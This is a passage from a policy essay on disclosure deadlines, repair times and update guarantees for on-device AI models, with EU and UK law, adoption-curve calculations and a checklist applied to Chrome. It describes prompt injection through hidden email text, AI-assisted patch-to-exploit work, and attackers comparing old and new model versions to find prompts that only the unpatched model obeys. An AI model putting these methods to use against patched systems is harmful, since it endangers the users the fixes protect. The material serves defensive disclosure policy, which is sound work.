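| Openwall lists | Message to the list | Day 14 at the latest | None |

RSAC waited 176 days from its report to publication, longer than any of the fixed limits in the table. Under Project Zero's new rule, RSAC would have published the attack on 13 January 2026, 70 days before Apple's fix.

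### Why a deadline speeds up repairs

A vendor pays for the engineers and the testing, while its users bear most of the harm if somebody attacks them. In simplified form, the vendor chooses the repair time T that minimises

C(T) + λL(T)

C is the cost of making the fix, which falls if the vendor has more time. L is the harm to users, which grows with time. λ is the share of that harm that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. If λ is below 1, the vendor takes longer than would be best for everyone. L rises steeply after the publication date, so even a vendor with a small λ has a reason to finish the fix before then.

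Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed a fuller version in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, where a public body sets the period of secrecy and the vendor then decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically releases it later than is best for society, and a shorter period leads to an earlier release. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

Data on real patches support the main prediction. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that rate stayed constant, an average wait of 100 days would shrink to 40. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same line of research also found open-source vendors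 to be quicker than others.

That estimate measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to make vendors act before it. Project Zero's record suggests that the threat of publication also gets bugs fixed. Security Magazine quotes the team as saying that, as of the start of 2020, vendors had fixed 97.7% of the issues it reported within the 90-day deadline. But there is no comparison group, and Project Zero has an unusual reputation for carrying out its threats.

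When a vendor misses the deadline, its users face more danger, and the Apple case gives an idea of how much. The table assumes that days after publication are four times as dangerous as days before it, so it counts each one as four days. It uses the installation curve from the Apple case and, as before, stops 120 days after the release.

| What might have happened | Weighted days per device |
|---|---|
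| Fix on day 160, details 16 days later (the real dates) | 345 |
| Fix on day 90, details the same day | 318 |
| Fix on day 90, details 30 days later | 245 |
| Details on day 90, fix on day 160 | 598 |

A 90-day deadline with publication the same day would have gained users 27 weighted days if Apple had met it and lost them 253 if Apple had missed it. Threatening to publish is therefore worthwhile only if the vendor has at least a 90% chance of meeting the deadline. If publication waits a further 30 days so that users can install the fix, the gain rises to 100 weighted days and the required chance falls to about 72%.

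This calculation treats the flaw as a one-off. The real threshold is probably lower, because a finder who keeps to a deadline also affects how fast the vendor handles the next report. But the calculation still shows how much the 30 days can matter when devices update slowly.

In 2020, Project Zero tried publishing details after a full 90 days, regardless of when the fix arrived. It then announced the 30-day delay after a patch (Willis, 2021). The new rule returns to the 2020 policy, but for a different reason.

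### Why the limits got shorter in 2026

A released fix shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. Experienced people used to need days to turn a fix into a working attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to build one in half an hour from fixes to the web framework React.

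That is one case, and Anand is an expert, but Project Zero has reached much the same view from its own work. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that an attack exists as soon as the patch does. If so, keeping the details secret for another 30 days mostly gives users a false sense of safety.

The Apple calculation would change if attackers could work out the attack from the fix itself. The danger would then have quadrupled on the release date regardless of what RSAC did. Allowing 30 days for installation would add no value to a deadline, and a deadline with or without those 30 days would be worth setting if the vendor had a better than 75% chance of meeting it.

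Apple released iOS 26.5.2 early, on 29 June 2026, instead of saving the fixes for a larger update, because it was concerned that AI tools could quickly turn known flaws into attacks. SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026) reports that Apple fixed nearly 30 flaws across its systems and knew of no attacks using them. An early release shortens the repair time, but owners still have to install it.

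Users may have little time to update once a vulnerability's details are published. Most exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within days of publication (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). On the Apple curve, only about 9% of devices have a fix one week after its release.

Flaws also stay secret for less time because several people find the same one. In April 2026 Anand reported a fault that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If people keep finding the flaw at that rate and one in 50 is a criminal, the chance that a criminal finds it is about 38% over 90 days and 15% over 30. Withholding details for less time lowers that risk only if the fix also comes sooner.

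Some open-source projects have stopped keeping many of their flaws secret. The widely used data-transfer tool curl has decided to take reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which Bressers (2026) welcomes in *Dear Open Source Developers*. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel's developers now handle flaws found with AI in public, with no period of secrecy. If AI tools keep finding the same bugs, keeping them secret mainly delays the fix.

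Some writers doubt that finding flaws faster calls for disclosing them faster. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that AI has sped up the finding of flaws more than their repair, and that dropping secrecy would only interrupt developers more often. He also distinguishes flaws that a small model can find on a desktop computer from those that take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. Many other people are likely to find the first kind, but not the second. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, also thinks AI's speed shouldn't override a process that depends on trust between people.

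The backlog of reported flaws in open-source software supports Dahlman's point about repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, so the rest shouldn't be counted as failures. But shortening the deadline wouldn't provide the people needed to review and test thousands of fixes.

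Vendors raised other objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said a sudden change would make flaws public while they were still learning to repair them quickly. Their staff might also fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. These objections persuaded the team to cut the limit in stages.

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) finds that when a flaw is urgent, most vendors lose time to testing and delivery rather than to writing the patch. One remedy is a remote switch tested in advance. In 2019 Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could eavesdrop.

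### Telling manufacturers before the public

Google has long tried to partly make up for slow Android updates by telling phone manufacturers about flaws at least a month before it publishes them in its bulletin, so that they can prepare their own updates. In 2025 it moved most fixes to a quarterly schedule, which can give manufacturers several months' notice. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, object that details shared with so many companies will leak, and that attackers could then exploit the flaws for months before owners get the fixes.

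Judging by when details became public, the older system worked fairly well. Farhang and colleagues studied 2,470 Android fixes from August 2015 to January 2019. Google released 94% of them no later than the month in which details appeared in public databases.

But for flaws in Qualcomm's chip software, Google's bulletin came an average of 308 days after Qualcomm had released its own fix. For flaws in Linux, the average delay was 325 days. Advance notice is of little use when a fix is already public, because anyone who reads the supplier's code can learn about the flaw.

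Secrecy can fail even when it is meant to last only a few days. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and the makers of Linux systems agreed to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any of those makers had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Openwall limits this risk partly by restricting who can join its lists. Members must have a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, since advance notice won't help the users of a company that takes much longer. Many phone manufacturers would not meet that standard. Acar and colleagues found an average delay of about 24 days after Google's bulletin, even for phones on a monthly schedule.

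Makers of AI models face the same choice when other companies' apps include their models. A maker could reasonably give ten large app developers two weeks' notice. If thousands of developers use the model, it would be safer to assume that the details will leak and to warn them all when the fix is ready.

### How far this applies to model flaws

A model's updated weights alone probably reveal much less to an attacker than a code patch does. An attacker who compares two versions of a program can usually find the few lines that changed. Between two versions of a model, a great many numbers change, and none of them shows which prompt used to work. Retraining may also have changed the model's tone, refusals and summaries at the same time, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the fix.

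This depends heavily on where the vendor put the fix:

- A list of blocked terms gives away nearly everything. If an attacker can read the file, the new entry is a clue to the attack.
- Code that strips invisible text from emails is an ordinary patch, and an AI tool could probably work out its purpose in minutes.
- An adapter reveals which feature changed, but not directly which input exploited it.
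- New weights reveal the least, especially if they come with many other improvements.

The fixes a vendor can ship soonest are also the easiest to reverse-engineer. If the first response to a flaw is a filter rule, withholding the details for a month after its release will achieve little. Withholding them is more useful when the fix is in new weights that take two months to reach most phones.

An attacker can also run the old and new models side by side on thousands of prompts and look for ones that only the old model obeys. AI tools could automate this search. It should be easier if the vendor's notes name the affected feature, but the attacker may still not find the right prompt.

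Many model fixes are only partial, which is another reason for caution about publishing details. Attackers can reword a published attack, and some of the new versions may work on phones that have the fix. The share of devices with the update is therefore an upper limit on the share that is safe.

One attack may also work on several companies' models, as in the sample report on the invented flaw. If the countdown to publication starts when the first vendor fixes the flaw, the attack may be published before the second vendor's users have a fix. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for a process for model developers to tell each other about serious risks and the measures against them. When a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic's policy is to inform everyone affected before publication.

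A finder should set a separate deadline for each vendor, counted from the day that vendor receives the report, and publish the details when the last deadline passes. Otherwise the vendor told last gets the least time. But the finder should tell all the vendors within a few days of each other, so that the first vendor's users don't wait longer than necessary for the details.

Finders should still publish model flaws in full eventually, because outsiders can't retest a fix properly without the original attack.

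### Four rules on one adoption curve

The table applies four rules to the installation curve from the Apple case (55% of devices after 45 days, 80% after 120). "Exposure" is the average number of days a device goes without the fix after the details are public. The staged rule gives a plain description of the flaw at release, without the working attack.

| Rule | Repair takes 30 days: details out | Exposure | Repair takes 160 days: details out | Exposure |
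|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, 90 days after the report | Day 90 | 18 days | Day 90 | 127 days |
| 30 days after release | Day 60 | 33 days | Day 190 | 33 days |
| When 70% of devices have the fix | Day 120 | 8 days | Day 250 | 8 days |
| Staged: description at release, attack at 70% | Day 30, then day 120 | 57 days, 8 of them with the attack public | Day 160, then day 250 | 57 days, 8 of them with the attack public |

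The table favours secrecy because it leaves out any effect the rule has on the vendor's repair time and the chance that someone else finds the flaw. With both left out, waiting longest always looks best by this measure. A rule that cut the repair time from 160 days to 30 would reduce the average device's exposure before the release by 130 days, far more than the differences between most of the rules.

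**A fixed date** is the simplest rule, and it rewards speed. A vendor that finishes a fix in 30 days gets 60 more for users to install it, while one that takes 160 days leaves its users badly exposed. The rule also removes the need to agree on whether a flaw is fixed, which Silvanovich says had required repeated messages with vendors. This matters even more for model flaws, where a fix may work only most of the time. The disadvantage of a fixed date is that it doesn't account for how fast devices update.

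**A delay after release** gives users the same amount of time to update before the details are published, however long the repair takes. On its own, it puts no pressure on the vendor, because the delay starts only when the vendor releases a fix. Project Zero's old policy solved this by adding a 90-day limit on the repair.

**An adoption rule** gives vendors with faster update channels a shorter window before details are published. For a cloud model, nearly all users have the fix on the first day, so the finder could publish almost immediately. In the fast-installation case considered for Apple, the share of users with the fix would pass 70% on the sixth day. On the real Apple curve, that takes 90 days.

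A finder who waits for 95% of devices to update might never publish the details, because a major iOS version usually peaks at about 85%. It is better to count only devices that are in use and can run the affected model, and to leave out phones that can no longer get updates. Waiting won't help the owners of those phones, who need to know about the flaw so they can turn the feature off.

A staged release is meant to warn users without giving attackers the method. Willis explains that Project Zero already does a version of this. Within about a week of a report, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The Openwall lists allow a finder to publish a full description first and the working attack 1 to 30 days later, depending on how long someone else would need to develop it.

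A staged release is safer than publishing everything 30 days after the fix if the description doesn't help attackers too much. If publishing the full attack is four times as dangerous as secrecy, the two approaches are equally safe on this curve when the description makes attacks about 2.5 times as likely. The description "A hidden instruction in an email can change its summary" is probably well below that level, because people have known about such attacks for years. A description that names the formatting trick that got past Apple's filters might not be below that level.

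### Stalling, and a limit the vendor can't move

One objection to an adoption rule is that it rewards vendors for being slow. The vendor usually has the only complete count of updated devices, and it often controls the pace of automatic updates. A vendor that wanted to delay bad publicity could spread the release over two more months and say it was being cautious. It could also refuse to give a figure, or include old phones in the total so that the updated share never reaches 70%.

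A hard outer limit removes most of the benefit of stalling. For a flaw in an on-device model, a finder could publish on the earliest of these dates:

1. The fix has reached 70% of the devices that are in use and can run the model.
2. It is 60 days since the release.
3. It is 120 days since the report.

A vendor that repairs the flaw in 30 days gets up to 60 days for installation, and the exposure after publication is 18 days on the Apple curve. With a 70-day repair, publication comes 50 days after the release and the exposure is 22 days. With a 160-day repair, publication comes 40 days before the fix and the exposure is 97 days. That is still bad, but it is 30 days less than under the fixed 90-day rule. If the vendor gives no adoption figures, the finder uses the other two dates.

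These numbers are a judgement. They allow more time than the new limits at Project Zero and Anthropic because retraining and testing a model can take longer than changing a few lines of code, and because attackers probably learn less from new weights than from a code change. If the fix is a filter rule or ordinary code, the second reason doesn't apply, and a shorter limit would make sense.

Disclosing details at the outer limit can do real harm if no fix is available. The finder can reduce it by publishing the description and a way for people to protect themselves, while holding back the working attack for up to 30 more days. HiddenLayer also expects a vendor that can't finish a fix in time to publish an advisory with possible mitigations. By day 120, the vendor has also had plenty of time to switch off the affected feature.

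If attackers are already using the flaw, even 30 days is too long. Anthropic aims for seven days in that case, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. A new model would be unlikely to reach most phones in two weeks, so the vendor would have to send a changed setting or a filter first. Users would need to know what to turn off until it arrived.

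## What update guarantees AI vendors should give

A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to repair one flaw. An update guarantee is broader, because the vendor gives it at the time of sale, before anyone knows which flaws the product has. Phone makers already guarantee years of system and security updates, and from December 2027 EU law will require at least five years of security fixes for most software that people install. That law probably covers prompt injections in on-device models, but it doesn't set a number of days for repairing a flaw or require vendors to publish how many devices have the fix.

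### What phone makers promise and the law requires

Google promises seven years of system and security updates for Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 onwards, and Samsung promises much the same for its flagship phones from the Galaxy S24 onwards. Both periods start at launch, so someone who buys the phone two years later gets five years. Neither promise clearly covers the weights of AI models that run on the phone.

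The UK's product security rules, in force since April 2024, require manufacturers to publish the minimum period for which a product will get security updates, but let them choose its length. Apple's UK statement for the iPhone 15 Pro Max gave at least five years. But when the EU's rules for smartphones took effect, Apple declined to give a specific promise and pointed to its record instead, according to heise online's *Despite Ecodesign Regulation*.

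*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023) sets out those EU rules, which have applied since 20 June 2025. The manufacturer must offer its system updates free of charge to every unit of a phone model for at least five years after the last unit goes on the market. Seven years of updates from launch is therefore long enough only if the manufacturer stops selling the phone within two years of launch.

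The wording has a gap, because the duty applies to manufacturers "if they provide" updates. ITdaily's *5 Years of OS Updates for Smartphones* criticises that "if" and describes a manufacturer launching phones with barely four years of guaranteed security updates. The overview in the European Commission's *Smartphones and tablets* omits the condition. The Commission's fuller answer, *Do Android update requirements cover only minor versions*, repeats the condition but adds that the purpose is for users to keep receiving updates. Only the EU's court can settle which reading is right.

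The same regulation requires phone makers to get security and corrective updates to users within four months of the operating system provider's release, and new functions within six. This is lenient, since the average delays that Acar and colleagues measured for each type of support would already meet the deadline. The four months also start only once a fix is released, so the rule doesn't limit how long developing it can take.

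The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and free of charge for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers the month and year support ends. Security updates must install automatically by default where that is suitable, though owners can postpone them or opt out.

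A developer that builds another company's model into its app has duties too. *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that a business becomes a manufacturer under the Act when it puts a model into a product and sells it under its own name. If the business finds a flaw in the model, it must tell the model's maker and share any fix it has written. These duties should shorten the upstream patch gap a little.

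One part of the Act, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of one must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty includes products already on the market.

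Few flaws in on-device models are likely to reach the authorities this way. The duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw, and a vendor that never sees its users' prompts will rarely have any. Flaws that researchers find in good faith are exempt, so RSAC's report to Apple wouldn't have triggered the duty.

The Act does not cover most cloud models. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the Commission's guidance of July 2026, which treats an app installed on a phone as a covered product but not software that runs remotely. The exception, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), is remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions. The Act may therefore cover the servers behind a phone's own AI features, though it mostly does not cover chatbots that people use in a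 browser.

### Does a fix to model behaviour count as a security update?

The Cyber Resilience Act appears to cover model weights, though a vendor could argue that they fall outside it because it defines software as computer code and weights are only numbers. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw of a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat", which refers to the whole product. Its preamble also gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities", though in a passage about high-risk AI systems. CMS lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that manufacturers take on with a model.

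A fix for the hypothetical email flaw would therefore very probably count. A fix for a jailbreak that only the phone's owner can use is harder to classify. A false or biased summary that nobody deliberately caused almost certainly isn't a vulnerability, although the EU's general product safety rules might apply if it were dangerous.

The smartphone rules may be broader here. They include "corrective updates", which fix bugs, errors or malfunctions in the operating system, and a bad summary could count as a malfunction. They also treat preinstalled apps that the owner can't uninstall as part of the operating system. A model built into iOS fits this definition better than one installed later with a browser.

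The EU's AI Act contains three possible duties to correct a model:

- Providers of high-risk AI systems must correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. An email summariser would not normally be high-risk.
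- The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Finck (2025) examines the robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 55, which apply only to models with "systemic risk". A phone model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to qualify.
- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expects providers to correct reported misuse, including ways around the safeguards.

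The last of these comes closest to a legal duty to fix a jailbreak. It covers only a narrow range of outputs and sets no deadline, and the correction has to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. An open-weight publisher, which can't update copies people have already downloaded, would presumably have to do less than a phone maker.

The table gives the most likely reading of each rule.

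| Rule | Applies from | Prompt injection | Jailbreak by the owner | Bad output with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | April 2024 | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| EU smartphone rules | 20 June 2025 | Probably, if the model is part of the operating system | Unclear | Perhaps, as a corrective update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027; reporting since September 2026 | Very probably | Unclear | No |
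| AI Act's new bans | 2 December 2026 | Only for the banned material | Yes, for the banned material | Yes, for the banned material |

### Six commitments and their targets

Vendors can make more precise promises than the laws require. In this table, "active devices" are those that can run the model and have been used in the past 28 days. All the numerical targets are inferred from the evidence on repairs and installation. The last column shows which ideas already have a legal basis.

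| Commitment | Target | Main cost | How to check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A channel for model fixes, separate from system updates | Settings, filters and adapters on 90% of active devices within 7 days | Testing on every supported model | Test phones that record when fixes arrive | Cyber Resilience Act, where feasible |
| Repair deadlines by severity | 90% of flaws repaired on time, with every miss published | More engineers; risk of hurried fixes | Compare with finders' own dates | Act requires repair "without delay" |
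| Published installation figures | New weights on 25%, 75% and 90% of active devices after 7, 30 and 90 days | Some loss of privacy | Compare with figures from app analytics | Inferred |
| Version numbers and safety notes | A note for every safety fix within 30 days of its release | Hints for attackers | Rerun the reported attack on both versions | Act, for security flaws only |
| Model support as long as the phone's | Same end date for both | Maintaining several old models | Test the oldest supported phone each year | Act requires at least five years |
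| A way to disable a feature | Off on 90% of online devices within 2 days | Lost features; possible abuse | A public drill twice a year | Inferred |

### A separate channel, and consent to use it

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features "where technically feasible". This often isn't feasible for a safety fix delivered as new weights, because the same numbers hold the fix and every other change. Filters and adapters can usually be shipped separately. With a separate channel for safety fixes, someone who disliked the look of iOS 26 could have received a filter rule without installing the new design.

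In the Apple case, getting the fix to 90% of devices within a week would have cut the average wait for installation from 57 days to 15, but Apple would have had to do more testing. Today, a fix for both iOS 26 and iOS 27 would need tests on three models, one in iOS 26 and two in iOS 27.

The Act could discourage vendors from retraining, because it treats a changed product as new, and requires a fresh assessment, if the change affects the product's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act. CMS considers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) a strong sign of such a change. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* welcomes revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to require a new assessment. Regulators should confirm that retraining a model to remove a flaw is normally a routine fix, so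 that vendors don't have a reason to keep adding crude filters instead.

Automatic delivery also raises the question of consent. In spring 2026, some Chrome users noticed that the browser had downloaded Gemini Nano, as a file of several gigabytes named weights.bin, without asking them. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google's reply that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud.

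The download also requires an unmetered connection, according to Android Authority. Deleting the files by hand doesn't stop Chrome from downloading them again, so people have to find the switch in the settings. On the reporter's Mac, Chrome took up about 1.5 GB without the model, and the 4 GB model would more than triple that.

The complaints were about the first download and don't show that people object to fixes for a model they have chosen to keep. A vendor could ask for consent once, before the first download, and state the download's size and purpose. That consent would also cover later safety fixes, which users could postpone. Asking again for each fix would leave more devices unprotected, since many people dismiss such messages.

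Google mentions scam detection as a use of the local model, so someone who turns off the model to save space may also lose protection against scams. Thurrott notes that some of Chrome's AI features don't need the local model, but the settings should show which protections do. Allowing small fixes to download over metered connections would also help, because some people never have an unmetered connection and a 10 KB filter rule costs almost nothing to download.

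App developers object that a faster update channel could break their apps more often. The vendor could limit new weights to four releases a year and give developers a preview 30 days before each one. It would ship urgent fixes as filters, which it can adjust quickly. If new weights cause problems, the vendor should be able to restore the old ones while keeping the new filter, so that the rollback doesn't bring back the flaw.

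### Repair deadlines that depend on the harm

The deadlines below start on the day of the report. If they started when the vendor accepted the report, a vendor that replied slowly would get extra time.

| Flaw | Reduce the danger within | Finish the repair within |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are already using it | 7 days | 30 days |
| A stranger can steal data or make the assistant act | 14 days | 60 days |
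| A stranger can only distort what the model writes | 30 days | 90 days |
| Only the device's owner can trigger it | No separate deadline | 180 days |

These limits are ambitious. Of the six prompt injections with known repair times, including Apple's, only ShadowLeak was clearly fixed within 60 days, though Google's repair to Gemini may have been that fast too. The limits in the first column are more realistic, because a vendor can reduce the danger by changing a setting or adding a filter while it works on the model.

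A 60-day repair would also fit the disclosure rule proposed earlier, which lets a finder publish no later than 120 days after the report. Users would have 60 days to install the fix. On the Apple curve, about 60% of devices would have it by then.

Manufacturers objected to fixed deadlines when the EU was drafting its smartphone rules. "Quality cannot be assured if deadlines for updates are mandatorily set," according to an industry paper published by the French trade association AFNUM (2022). Their objection is reasonable, especially for models, because a rushed retraining could make a model refuse many harmless requests. A vendor should therefore be allowed to miss the second deadline if it keeps the temporary protection in place and publishes the reason.

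Vendors might also rate a flaw as less serious to gain time. Publishing each rating with the report date would let the finder challenge it, ideally before an independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed.

EU law doesn't currently impose a schedule like this one. Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidance doesn't require manufacturers to fix every known vulnerability immediately or in a particular order. The technical standards for the Cyber Resilience Act could still add a schedule. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not formally recognised any standard for showing compliance with the Act by late July 2026.

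### Counting fixed devices without tracking people

On the Apple curve, about 9% of devices have the fix after 7 days, 37% after 30 and 70% after 90. The targets for new weights at those points are 25%, 75% and 90%. Assuming adoption rises linearly between points, meeting the targets would cut the average time a device is unprotected during the 90 days from about 50 days to 28. The low first target gives the vendor a week to notice a bad update before most people have it.

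Publishing the figures should take little effort, but collecting them could reveal something about each owner. Apple already receives a device's identification number when it approves a system update, so it could count those updates without collecting anything new. To count model files that have finished installing, Apple would need the phone to send an extra signal.

A method called randomised response can hide the individual answers. Software on each phone picks one of two options with equal probability. Either it reports truthfully whether the phone has the fix, or it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If f is the true share of phones with the fix, the expected share of "yes" answers is

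y = f/2 + 1/4

so the vendor can calculate f = 2y − 1/2. If 60% of phones report "yes", about 70% have the fix. A phone without the fix still reports "yes" a quarter of the time, so one answer proves nothing about its owner. With 100,000 phones taking part, the estimate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the truth.

Outsiders also need a way to check the vendor's count. Apps could do this if the operating system reported whether the model is current. A full version number would be more informative, but it would also help advertisers recognise individual phones. A malicious app could use even a yes-or-no answer to find vulnerable phones. The vendor could limit that risk by providing the answer only on a small, random sample of devices.

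### Notes that name the fix

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to publish a description of each vulnerability they fix, the products affected, the possible harm and the severity. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing earlier would be too risky. Microsoft's note "includes improvements" would not be enough for an update that fixed a prompt injection vulnerability.

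Model flaws need more detail than the Act requires, because many fixes are only partial. A useful note on the invented email flaw might read:

> In the smaller variant of Model 4.3, hidden text in an email could change its summary. In our tests, the reported attack worked in 124 of 200 runs before the fix and 3 of 200 after it. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. The larger variant was not affected.

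An engineer could write this note in perhaps an hour, since the vendor needs the test results anyway. With it, developers know to expect slightly more refusals, and the finder knows what to retest. The vendor can leave out the attack's exact wording until the disclosure window ends. Vendors should also publish this kind of note with fixes for bias or dangerous advice, which the Act doesn't cover when no attacker is involved.

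### Support for old models

If a phone gets security updates for seven years but its AI model gets fixes for only three, its owner could easily believe that the whole phone is still safe after the third year. The simplest promise is to give both the same end date and print it on the box.

An update guarantee could become expensive. Suppose a vendor releases new weights every year in two sizes and supports each set for seven years. If old phones can't run newer weights, the vendor will eventually have to maintain 14 sets. It can reduce the number by designing new models to fit old phones, or by fixing old models only with filters and adapters.

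The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer, in some cases, fix only the latest major version of its software, provided users can move to it without paying for the software or for new hardware. Apple might therefore be allowed to fix a flaw only in iOS 27 for phones that can run it, but it couldn't expect other owners to buy a new phone. The EU's smartphone rules are weaker on this point, because the European Commission reads them as not requiring features that an older phone's hardware can't support. A vendor might try to withhold a repaired model from older phones because it needs more memory.

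Flaws that remain after support ends can be easy to exploit. Deng and colleagues found that about 90% of the ordinary vulnerabilities on unpatched Android devices require no action from the user and little skill from the attacker. Prompt injections may differ, but an email summariser also processes whatever strangers send. The last update for an old phone should therefore offer to turn off features that process messages from strangers, and leave on those that only rewrite the owner's text.

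### An off switch with limits

Some devices won't be able to install a fix, because they are too old or too full, or because the fix isn't ready. The vendor then needs a way to turn off the affected feature, as Apple did with group FaceTime calls in 2019. Owners should also be able to turn the feature off themselves, and updates shouldn't turn it back on.

A phone that is offline won't receive the vendor's instruction, but it won't receive new emails either, so the danger mostly returns when it reconnects. The phone could check for changed settings then, before the model reads any new messages. This doesn't protect everyone, because malicious text could still reach an offline phone from a memory stick or another device nearby.

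The more serious objection is that a remote switch gives the vendor power over something people have bought. Governments could use it as well. The US order against Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw a cloud model from everyone within hours, and a similar order could reach phones. Vendors that control the operating system can already remove features through ordinary updates, so a switch mainly lets them act faster and with less notice. That is still a good reason to limit it:

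- Each instruction turns off one feature, and the screen shows the reason.
- It expires after 30 days unless the vendor publicly renews it.
- The owner can turn the feature back on if the risk falls only on them.
- The vendor keeps a public log of every use, including those a government ordered, where the law allows it.

The right to override will leave some phones vulnerable. That seems acceptable for an email summariser, because the phone's owner may need the summaries more than they fear an instruction hidden in an email. It would be harder to defend for a feature that can send messages to other people.

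### A checklist applied to Chrome

A buyer can ask any vendor of an on-device model the following questions. The answers here are for a school that, in December 2026, is considering Chrome's built-in model for 2,000 laptops. A regulator could ask the same questions, because the Cyber Resilience Act lists browsers as "important" products, which face stricter assessment from December 2027.

| Question | Good answer | Chrome's built-in model | Result |
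|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model fix arrive without a system update? | Yes, with small fixes separate from new weights | Checks for weights when the browser starts and for adapters daily | Pass |
| Does the vendor ask before the first download? | Yes, stating size and purpose | Users complained of silent downloads in 2026 | Fail |
| Are there repair deadlines for model flaws? | Days from the report, by severity | None in Google's guide to the model | Fail |
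| Does the vendor publish installation figures? | After 7, 30 and 90 days | None by model version | Fail |
| Can the owner see the model version? | Yes, in the settings | Yes, on an internal page | Pass |
| Do release notes name safety fixes? | Yes, with test results | No separate notes in Google's guide | Fail |
| Does the model have a support end date? | Month and year | None in Google's guide | Fail |
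| Can the owner turn the model off for good? | Yes, and it stays off | Yes, and the switch also deletes the files | Pass |
| Can the vendor disable one feature remotely? | Yes, with limits and regular drills | Undocumented | Unknown |

The school could reasonably let pupils use the model to proofread their own writing, where an attacker has little chance to interfere. Before using it to summarise web pages, the school should ask Google for written repair deadlines, safety notes and an end date. If the answers aren't good enough, an administrator can disable the model by policy.
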